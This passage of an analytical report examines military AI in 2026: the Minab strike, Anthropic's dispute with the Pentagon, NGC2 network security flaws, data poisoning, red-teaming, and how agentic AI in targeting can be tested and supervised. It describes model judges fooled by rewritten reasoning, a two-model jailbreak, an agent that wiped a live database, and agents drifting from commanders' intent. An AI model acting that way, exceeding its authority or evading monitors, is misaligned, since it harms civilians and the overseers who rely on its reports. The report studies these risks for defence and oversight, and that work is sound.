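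Finally, the system should log which version of a record each person saw, which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and what each model produced. Logs wouldn't have prevented the strike, but they would have let investigators establish within days what Claude and Maven had contributed. They would also show how often staff dismiss alerts when nothing goes wrong, which is the kind of near-miss evidence the Army lacked for the Patriot.

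*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 questioned whether human approval is enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their concern. The military already had several layers of human review, but an additional reviewer adds very little when everyone relies on the same outdated record.

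### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the strike, President Trump banned Anthropic from all federal contracts, as Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* recounts. The government allowed six months to phase Claude out, so it was still in Maven when the war began. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

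In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic's argument is strongest on the burden of proof. Directive 3000.09 requires those who want to field a weapon to show that it works, so a lack of good evidence is reason enough to wait. A general-purpose language model has no specification for choosing whom to attack, and its developer is well placed to know how it fails.

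Küsters and Conradie describe an experiment that gives some support for caution. In a simulated nuclear crisis, three leading models, including a version of Claude, never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that models may behave differently in real operations. The experiment tested strategy rather than target recognition, so it can't be used to estimate a weapon's error rate. Amodei didn't give an error rate in his statement either, or define what level of reliability would be enough.

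The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesperson said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and officials argued that a supplier shouldn't dictate military decisions. Their argument was a serious one, because commanders, unlike company executives, answer to elected leaders and the law, and forces need to know a tool will remain available in a crisis. A supplier usually can't see classified test results, so a blanket ban could block a narrow use the military had tested well, such as defending a ship against missiles. The Pentagon also has its own rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons.

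But a lawful purpose doesn't make a system reliable. Attacking an enemy naval base can be lawful, but the Minab record was still wrong. The Pentagon can also waive or rewrite its own approval rules, whereas it could not change a contractual limit on its own. Küsters and Conradie side with Anthropic on this, and criticise officials for treating safeguards as "woke AI" rather than as a means of control.

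Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign threats, and the company sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while that case continued. The rulings concerned the government's powers and the company's rights, so neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to use in a weapon.

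An independent tester with access to both the model and classified data could examine that question. The two sides would first have to agree on a particular weapon, its operating envelope and an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. That rate would determine how many failure-free trials the tester needed, all on the same version of Claude.

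## Security of the Army's new command network

The record that listed the Minab school as a military site was old, and no one has reported that it was tampered with. But an enemy who got into an army's network could insert false records and read the true ones. In September 2025 a senior Army technology official warned that the prototype of the Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), was open to that kind of intrusion.

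### What NGC2 connects

The Army wants NGC2 to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies, airspace and other jobs with one shared pool of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes its four layers and the money the Army requested for each in fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | What it does | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Stores and processes data on servers and in the cloud | $1,211 million |
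| Data | Gives every application a common source of information | $140 million |
| Application | Provides the maps and planning tools that soldiers use | $215 million |

Every application relies on the data layer, but it gets only 4 per cent of the money, presumably because software costs less than radios and servers.

The Ivy Sting 2 exercise, held in Colorado in autumn 2025, used the network as a targeting chain. A drone filmed a firing range, the network carried the video to the cloud, and a recognition model marked a tank, generating a fire mission for the artillery. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype, describes the exercise in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). He says that people still looked at the target before anyone decided to fire, and that the model had so far worked against one target, whose location the soldiers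 roughly knew.

Ellis also described the older arrangement, in which each specialist who clears airspace has a separate machine. Merging those machines lets everyone use a correct report at once, but it can also spread a false one, as a shared air picture for Patriot batteries can.

Assurance for the network has to cover who can read and change the data, as well as whether each program processes it correctly. Suppose the model correctly labels a tank, but someone has changed the tank's position in the shared data by 300 metres. An officer approves the strike, the crew fires accurately, and the shell lands on a farmhouse. Separate tests of the model and the gun would have found nothing wrong. Even if the data is correct, a user who shouldn't have access might open an unconfirmed sighting and mistake it for an approved target.

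### The September 2025 memo

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo on its security on 5 September 2025. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports Chiulli's finding that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

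An intruder who stole one soldier's login could therefore have reached the whole system. Without logs, the Army would have struggled to discover the theft or work out what the intruder had read or changed. Chiulli concluded that the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access" meant the system should be treated as "very high risk". Chiulli also blamed management, writing that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

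Eleven days after the memo, an artillery battery took part in a live-fire exercise with the prototype at Fort Carson, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Anduril, the defence company leading the work, later wrote that soldiers had fired 26 live missions there.

### What the Army and the contractors replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Palantir's statement could be true without contradicting Chiulli, whose complaints included other companies' applications and the lack of control over users.

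Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone on 3 October that the Army had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army also said the fixes let the September exercise begin "without delay", according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

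The three applications had more than 600 unassessed vulnerabilities between them, so clearing them all in 11 days would have meant assessing about 55 a day. That is possible if most were trivial, as findings from automated scans often are. But if Garciga was right about the remaining application, the Army either kept it off the network during the exercise or left it on with known flaws.

Public evidence on the fixes is uneven:

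| Fault in the memo | What officials have said since |
|---|---|
| Users could open everything | In October 2025 the Army's network chief still described finer access control as a goal |
| No logs of users' actions | Monitoring tools can detect and isolate a misbehaving application, but officials have said little about user logs |
| Unassessed outside software | Every application now gets code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entry |

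The access control in the first row would decide each request by comparing the user's role and clearance with labels on the data. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the network chief, described it as an Army goal in GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The control depends on someone labelling the data correctly, which is a large job.

The claim about software reviews comes from Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command systems, in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Welch had said in 2025 that the Army could admit new software in days, down from nearly a year. Faster paperwork could explain much of the difference, but so could shallower reviews. To tell which, an outside team could plant known flaws in sample applications and count how many the review catches.

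Fixing all the faults would not reveal whether anyone had already exploited them, because a log that starts in October contains no record of intrusions in September. No public report suggests that an enemy got in.

### The network in 2026

Axios reported that by July 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril was also leading work with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, on a common data layer for the whole Army. A common layer should make it easier to fix a flaw everywhere at once, but every unit would have the flaw until it was fixed.

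In May the 4th Infantry Division fought an exercise in Colorado under cyber and electronic attack. The Army had promised a "full readout" of how the network performed against the red team, which played the enemy, but doesn't appear to have published one. According to GAO, the Army evaluated an earlier exercise and reported progress in every layer. The Army also reported that the exercise hadn't stressed the transport layer to full capacity, and it left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events.

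About 10,000 soldiers then took the network to the Mojave Desert in July. Monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The quarantine worked, but Axios doesn't report what the investigators found, so it's unclear whether the alarm was correct. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often, and that some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

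On 29 July the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread to more units. III Armored Corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September, and I Corps was to get all four layers, starting with software in October (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In the same month the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), each of which is more outside software to review.

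The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal year 2032. Welch has acknowledged that later units may have less time to learn the system than the two test divisions had, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. This matters for security because a network's users are often the first to notice when it behaves strangely.

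### False scenes and corrupted lessons

An enemy can also mislead a targeting chain without breaking into the network. Armies have used decoys and camouflage for centuries, and a good decoy fools people as well as software. Learned models can also be fooled by patterns that a person would ignore. Researchers have shown this with physical objects, but mostly in controlled conditions. DARPA considers the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

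Ordinary network security gives little protection against decoys. A digital signature can prove that a picture came from a particular drone and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the tank in the picture is real. Comparing different kinds of sensors helps, as long as the second sensor's result doesn't depend on the first's, because a decoy that looks real on an ordinary camera may look wrong on a thermal one.

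Corrupted training data, usually called data poisoning, introduces errors during training that the model then repeats in use. A harmless version of this occurred at Ivy Sting 2, where soldiers spent a week training the model to identify wrecked vehicles on the range as tanks, because the wrecks were the targets. That was sensible for an exercise, but in war the same model might lead units to waste shells on wrecks. The Army therefore has to track which data went into each version of the model, even when no enemy is involved.

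Welch also said that soldiers' responses to the model's recommendations are a form of training. If so, a soldier who hastily approves false targets could train the model to produce more of them. Anyone who can enter responses can influence later versions of the model, so the access controls and logs that Chiulli found missing would also protect the training data.

Spot checks are a weak defence against a small amount of poisoning. Suppose 500 of a million training images have corrupted labels. If reviewers check 1,000 images at random, the chance that they see even one bad label is

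1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. Reviewers would do better to record where each image came from and look hardest at sources they have little reason to trust.

### What defenders measure

Testing without an adversary can't settle whether the command network is secure. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, points out that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves against an active adversary.

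DARPA's main effort to fill the gap is SABER, a programme that is building a red team for military AI. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that it would test whether a team with specialised tools assesses battlefield systems better than a team without them. That comparison is useful because a red team that finds no weaknesses may just be bad at finding them. The test systems include a ground vehicle with cameras and laser sensors and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider several sensors together, and organisers will vary how much the team knows about the system. DARPA doesn't appear to have published results by early December 2026.

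Some comparable results come from civilian-style research on machines that pool what their sensors detect. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a method for spotting manipulated objects in the pooled data. (The method is also called SABER but has no connection with DARPA's.) Three measurements matter:

- The detection rate is the share of manipulations that the method catches. For a single manipulated object it ranged from about 46 to 87 per cent, depending on the attack.
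- The false alarm rate is the share of honest data that the method flags. It was roughly 1 to 2 per cent.
- ROC-AUC is the chance that the method rates a random manipulated case as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The method scored between 0.80 and 0.97 for one object and at least 0.94 for three.

A method with a high ROC-AUC can still give analysts many false alarms to check. Suppose a network handles 10,000 reports a day and an enemy has manipulated ten of them. With a detection rate of 87 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the method would raise about 209 alarms, of which only nine would be real. The same base-rate effect affected the Patriots. Analysts who dismiss 200 false alarms a day may well dismiss the nine real ones too.

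Averages are also less useful in security than in ordinary testing. Rain falls regardless of where a recogniser is weakest, but an enemy will look for the attack that works. If the method misses 13 per cent of one kind of attack and 54 per cent of another, an enemy who learns this will use the second, so commanders should plan around 54 per cent. Testers should therefore report the worst result as well as the mean, and state how much the red team knew when it achieved the worst result.

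A red team's expertise affects what it can find. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about commercial AI companies, says that cyber specialists usually lack experience of attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may not know how state hackers operate. It proposes separate exercises for each group. DARPA plans to combine their skills in one team. Separate exercises are easier to staff, but a network like NGC2 needs at least some combined ones. An intruder could use a gap in access control to reach a model's data, and either group working alone might not test that whole route.

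### Field early or certify first

The Army openly favors speed. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough", and the Army's acquisition chief speaks of "speed and acceptable risk". Ellis told reporters that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever". The Army scans software as it joins the network and keeps scanning it while it is in use.

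There is a good case for this. Certification describes one version on one date, and NGC2 changes constantly. Soldiers also find problems that a laboratory would miss. An early version of the tablet software made troops type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and vendors redesigned it so that they could log in once. An inspector might have approved the original, although soldiers under fire would have been tempted to leave their tablets unlocked. (The new design needs its own test, of how long a captured tablet keeps working.)

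WIN-T, the network that NGC2 is replacing, was also insecure. Fortune (2016) quotes the Pentagon's operational test office as finding that WIN-T "continues to demonstrate cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The Army had it in 11 combat brigades at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army's $12bn mobile internet network contains cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Formal testing had not made WIN-T secure, but the test office published a warning, whereas the public learned of NGC2's faults from a leaked memo.

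The weakness in the Army's argument is that some harm can't be repaired afterwards. Engineers can patch a slow map overnight, but they can't retrieve stolen plans or call back a fired shell. Promises to mature a system later also have a mixed record. GAO found that nine weapon programmes that entered a fast-track route since 2018 with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. The comparison is rough because software is easier to change than most weapons.

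The Army needn't make the same choice for every part of the network. It could field maps and supply tools early, while requiring proof that access control, logging and the link to the guns work before a unit takes the system to war. Welch makes a similar distinction for air defence and other rapid-fire control systems, where he puts "life and safety" ahead of integration. Logging should come first because the policy of fixing faults in use depends on noticing them.

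To compare the two policies, the Army could start by counting how long severe flaws stay open. If each monthly update to the new network brings 25 severe flaws and each stays open for 14 days, the total is 25 × 14 × 12 = 4,200 flaw-days a year. If the old network has ten severe flaws that nobody fixes, its total is 10 × 365 = 3,650, which is slightly lower. If repairs took seven days instead, the new network's total would fall to 2,100. The answer depends on repair times that the Army must already have but hasn't published. The Army should also give far more weight to a flaw that lets someone alter a fire mission than to one that crashes a calendar.

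A direct experiment would be better. While NGC2 spreads to new units, the Army could choose at random which ones get each update immediately and which get it after a full review. The same red team could attack both groups while testers record how often and how quickly defenders noticed the attacks, and how many planted false reports reached a simulated fire mission. If defenders caught 60 per cent of 40 attacks in one group and 80 per cent of 40 in the other, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance, so the experiment would need several exercises. It should also include units still using the old network, since those soldiers are the ones harmed by waiting.

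Congress has some leverage to ask for such evidence. In December, The Washington Times (2025) described a version of the 2026 defence authorisation act that would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until Driscoll reported to Congress on the programme. The Army has since requested about $4 billion for 2027, and the pace of the rollout depends on funds, according to Ceder's *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026). Lawmakers could tie funding for each new group of units to red-team results from the previous group.

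## AI agents in command and control

Most programs in a targeting chain have a fixed job, such as labeling vehicles or calculating blast radius, and people decide which to run and in what order. An AI agent, which is a program built around a language model, takes over some of those decisions. It receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, uses other software to carry them out and continues until it judges that it has met the goal.

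On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to use such agents in battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, European and Southern commands. The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

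The Pentagon didn't specify the tests, who would run them or what result would stop the project. Its existing rules leave much of this open. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover decision support, and the guidebook on testing autonomous systems excludes agents that take no physical action. Yet the project's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to the January strategy that created it (Department of War, 2026).

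### What an agent does differently

Suppose a commander types: "Find any missile launchers that could threaten the port tonight." A conventional program would search the feeds that engineers had connected, using filters they had set. An agent might work like this:

1. It breaks the request into smaller goals, such as finding recent sightings and estimating each launcher's range.
2. It chooses its sources. It might search last week's drone reports and skip the intercepted radio messages.
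3. It uses tools. If a sighting is doubtful, it might request another drone flight.
4. It consults its memory, which might show that reports from one district have been wrong twice.
5. It delegates. One subagent checks the roads and another estimates travel times, and both reply in ordinary sentences.
6. It reviews the results, then either repeats some steps or gives the commander a short list.

Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so small differences can grow. If the agent makes its most common choice 95 per cent of the time at each of 20 steps, about 36 per cent of runs (0.95²⁰) will make that choice at every step. The other runs may reach the same answer by different paths, but a tester who has watched one run has seen only one path.

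### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods could support promises like the Pentagon's. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 test practices. They then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that the methods make about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

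| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent builds new sequences of actions as it goes |
| Specification | They know the inputs in advance | The agent picks its own sources |
| Specification | The set of connected systems is fixed | Tools and subagents can join after approval |
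| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early variation carries forward, and so does memory |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its own priorities |
| Assembly | Tested parts remain a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another's input |
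| Supervision | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Behaviour shifts, work speeds up and there is more to watch |

If an AI agent changes after testing, this mainly weakens the argument in the assurance case that connects the evidence to the claim. Even if testers ran every required trial and reported the results honestly, those results may no longer describe the agent.

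Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of test methods and the known properties of agents. They didn't test any agents, and classified programmes may use better methods than the public documents describe. The inference is hard to dispute for memory, since memory is meant to change what the agent does. Only trials can show how much that matters in practice.

### A naval watch and a campaign plan

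Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with five imagined uses of agents in command. In one, an agent maintains the shared map of a naval task group by merging allied reports with data from radar, airborne surveillance and underwater sensors. It decides which ship or aircraft to query next by judging where the map has gaps, so if it misses a gap, it won't look for the missing information.

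Suppose testers want to know how fog affects the map. In clear weather the agent mostly uses data from aircraft and misidentifies 4 per cent of ships. In fog it relies more on underwater sensors and misidentifies 9 per cent. The testers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fog and how much from a poor choice of sources. They could log every query and repeat some runs with the sources fixed, but the repeated runs wouldn't test how well the agent chooses sources.

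The agent also carries the map from one watch to the next. If it sees a slow vessel at noon and infers that it is a fishing boat, that label can still be on the map at midnight, three watch changes later. Richard and colleagues point out that the agent hands over its inferences and observations without marking which is which. Because the software hasn't changed, current practice doesn't call for a retest. With six watches a day, an agent at sea for 30 days goes through 180 handovers, while its testers may have tried only a few. Wiping its memory at each handover would return it to the state they tested but defeat the purpose of having the agent.

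Another scenario involves a planning agent that splits a campaign among three subagents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Suppose the strike subagent plans to attack a bridge at 06:00. The supply subagent schedules fuel to arrive at noon for an afternoon attack, and the intelligence subagent sends its drones the day before. Each plan is sound on its own timetable, so each subagent would pass if tested separately. The conflict appears only when the planning agent combines the plans. Staff officers might have noticed it while talking to each other, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

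Two headquarters could also give the agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake. As the campaign develops, the agent changes its priorities without waiting for an order. It may be responding sensibly to new intelligence or may have misunderstood the commander's intent, and the output can look the same either way.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole system of agents will behave. They derive ten narrower claims from the first three groups of assumptions and look for methods that could provide evidence for each. Testers would measure the relevant property, and the official who approves the system would decide whether the result was acceptable.

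| Claim | Candidate method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Sample scenarios from a declared operating envelope, as makers of driverless cars do | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps behind a good answer | Score each step, or check logs against rules | Scoring is slow, and automated judges can be fooled |
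| Rules block dangerous actions before they happen | Put a checker between the model and its tools | Goals in ordinary language are too vague to prove |
| Testers can tell changed behaviour from normal variation | Repeat identical runs, then monitor the agent in use | A good average can hide unstable tasks |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Study logs, replay runs and alter one memory at a time | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
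| Corrections reach everything that relied on bad information in time | Trace and repair dependent records | Harm can build up before every copy changes |
| Testers can measure how a team differs from its separately tested members | Test the whole team with different structures | Methods for attacking whole teams are immature |
| Testers can observe and measure the exchanges between agents | Distort messages and follow the effects | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still emerging |
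| Testers can trace a failure and its spread | Plant known errors between agents | Checks at handovers can miss well-formed falsehoods |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in a team | Monitor the team for changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

A bounded mission for the naval agent might be to suggest which sensor to query, for up to six ships in one named sea, without recommending targets. Testers could sample that role far more thoroughly than "battle management". But commanders may want an agent most in unexpected situations, which are the most likely to fall outside the boundary.

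Testers also have to judge the whole sequence of steps. Suppose the agent correctly identifies a distant ship as a tanker, but only by having a destroyer switch on its radar while the task group is trying to hide. A test that graded only the label would pass the agent. Grading every step is much more work, since 1,000 runs of 20 steps each give testers 20,000 steps to grade instead of 1,000 labels.

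Testers could use another language model to judge an agent's runs, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider model judges better suited to flagging runs for closer examination than to certifying an agent.

A program that checked each action the agent proposed could have kept the radar off. It would block any order to transmit from a ship under radio silence unless an officer had approved it. Like the run-time monitor that keeps a drone inside its search area, the checker would work however badly the model behaved, provided it had a correct list of the ships under radio silence. Detecting that the agent had left out an important fact would be harder, because nobody can turn "show the commander everything important" into an equally exact rule.

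Testers measure variation by repeating a task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. The average success rate alone can mislead them, because an agent that averages 90 per cent might succeed nine times in ten on every task, or always succeed on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other ten. An enemy who discovered those ten tasks could exploit the agent's failures on them every time.

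Normal variation also makes later changes hard to detect. Suppose testers repeat 100 runs a week and treat 84 or fewer successes as a warning. An agent with a true success rate still at 90 per cent would set off the warning in about 4 per cent of weeks, or about twice a year. If the true rate fell to 84 per cent, the warning would come in only about half the weeks. The problem can be worse with teams of agents. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, in which the effects reported for seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

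Agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a team. In one cited experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker was deliberately exploiting the combination, so 43 per cent isn't an estimate for a military team, but the result is a good reason to retest the whole team when someone adds an agent.

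Many of the candidate methods come from preprints, and researchers haven't validated them in command and control. The ten claims are a useful agenda for testers, but a programme that adopted the list would still have to produce the test results.

### Evidence with an expiry date

An agent's memory can make its test results out of date without any declared change, and declared changes may come quickly too. In the January strategy, the Department of War told its AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.)

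Even at 20 realistic trials a day, testers could complete only 600 in 30 days. If the agent passed them all, the testers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about one in 200.

Richard and colleagues want the evidence to have defined expiry conditions and an owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Fielding then becomes a continuing decision, because someone has to keep checking that the grounds for approval still hold. Approval of the naval agent might expire when:

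- 90 days have passed
- engineers replace its model or add a tool or subagent
- it moves to a different sea or faces a new kind of deception
- its behaviour goes beyond the variation that testers measured.

The agent could then return to a role supported by stronger evidence, such as fetching documents on request, until testers had renewed the approval. A time limit alone would be a poor safeguard, especially one as long as the three years that approvals would last under the Coons-Reed bill.

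To check whether a fielded agent's behaviour has changed since approval, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved version and regularly give both the same sample of live inputs. Suppose they disagree on 30 out of 200. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 12 per cent of inputs, testers would expect 24 disagreements even without any change, so 30 is only weak evidence of change. Even a clear difference may not be a fault, since the fielded agent should have learned things the copy has not. People would have to examine the disagreements to find out which version was right.

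Richard and colleagues also borrow from medical regulation the idea of approving a limited range of changes in advance. Such a plan might let engineers correct a map without a full retest but still require one if they replaced the model. Richard and colleagues do not specify how much change should trigger a retest or withdrawal, and deciding this may be the hardest part of running such a scheme.

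### Can anyone supervise the agents?

Richard and colleagues identified supervision as a problem but did not assess ways to solve it. Assessing solutions would require experiments on people, which were not among the test methods they reviewed. Researchers would also need a reliable measure of the agent's performance to judge whether operators trusted the agent too much or too little.

In one of their scenarios, an agent continuously proposes new assignments for military units, and officers have the least time to check each proposal when the fighting is busiest. If officers approve nearly everything, such experiments would have to examine whether the agent is very good or the officers have stopped checking properly. Recording rejections and the reasons would help, as would planting errors in the proposals.

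The number of agents adds to the difficulty. Stanley told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), that the Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents. His examples included searching legislation, so many probably do office work, where mistakes are less dangerous. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, who runs a technology company, warned about confident agents "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call" and cited a business whose agent had wiped a live database.

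### Davidovic's argument

The ethicist Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some agents could make human judgment ineffectual even if a person approved every strike. Most proposed rules for military AI require human judgment in some form. Davidovic takes this requirement to mean, at a minimum, that a person's judgment must help explain why a force struck one target rather than another.

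Much of that explanation lies in which intelligence reports someone collected, which they trusted and how they combined them. An agent that does this work takes over decisions about what to look for, when to consult a person, and how to interpret the data and the commander's instructions. As it sets smaller goals and builds up memories, its behaviour can move further from what the commander intended. The person who approves the strike then judges a case that the agent has assembled.

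Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith. The missing video explains the wrongful charge more than the prosecutor's signature does.

Davidovic considers three objections:

- Developers and testers exercise judgment before the agent is fielded. Davidovic replies that their intentions can't adequately explain what it later does with new goals and memories.
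- People can monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic thinks it would process too much data for this, so the monitor would have to be another AI system.
- A person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers that this person, like the prosecutor, depends on evidence that someone else has selected.

Davidovic therefore calls the risk "potentially unmitigable", but considers a ban on using these agents to combine data and manage battles unrealistic. Davidovic instead proposes relying less on nominal human control, developing new tests, building safeguards that no language model interprets, and limiting how far human judgment can be from the outcome.

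The argument is weaker against an agent with a narrow job. If the agent only fetches documents that an analyst requests, the analyst still makes most of the decisions about what to look for. A fixed rule could also make the agent list the sources it didn't consult, so the prosecutor would at least know that a video went unopened. This resembles the safeguards Davidovic recommends and suggests that narrower claims could reduce the risk in some roles. But a list of 5,000 unread reports would be little use to an officer with two minutes, and none of the ten claims guarantees that the important report reaches the officer.

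Commanders have always depended on staff who choose what to show them, and a human analyst can miss an alibi too. But if an agent leaves one out, there may be no person who made that choice. Davidovic's argument is therefore stronger on responsibility than on safety. Safety depends largely on whether agents or analysts make more dangerous mistakes, which testers can measure.

### The military case for agents

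The military's main argument is speed. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines in the war with Iran "from days into seconds". *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Another official said the number of Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September.

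Those figures show that the military can work quickly and that many people use Maven, but not how many of the 13,000 targets were correct. The campaign included the strike on the Minab school. The figures also describe Maven, not the agents that the Pentagon is now adding.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes large military staffs as too slow and vulnerable to Chinese cyber attacks, jamming and long-range missiles, and proposes smaller headquarters supported by AI. If 20 people with agents could do the work of 200, their headquarters would be harder to find and an attack on it would kill fewer people, even if the agents didn't help it strike more targets.

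The Air Force's DASH trials offer some support for faster planning. The best software in the third trial produced a much larger share of valid plans than people did, and the project's director, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), said the team saw no hallucinations. In the second trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A different adjustment might make software worse just as quickly, so results from before an update may be a poor guide to performance afterwards.

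An experiment could test the safety part of Davidovic's argument against the military's case. Researchers would give two similar staffs the same intelligence on 200 suspected military sites and hide in each file one fact showing that the site was civilian. One staff would prepare the cases with agents and the other with analysts. If the fact reached the commander in 180 cases with agents and 150 with analysts, the difference would be much too large to be due to chance, and refusing to use agents could mean more mistaken strikes. If the results were reversed, greater speed would be a poor reason to accept the extra mistakes.

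The agents would still have left out the crucial fact in 20 cases. If no analyst chose to omit it, the official who approved the agents for that role could reasonably bear responsibility, provided the approval named that official and was still valid.

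## The 2026 bill to write verification into American law

On 8 June 2026 Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make a single official responsible for approving each autonomous weapon and give every approval an expiry date. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that funds defence, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute, so the Pentagon couldn't change those rules without Congress.

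In a press release, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards, presumably including Anthropic. The bill's stated policy is still to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

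### Two reviews by one official

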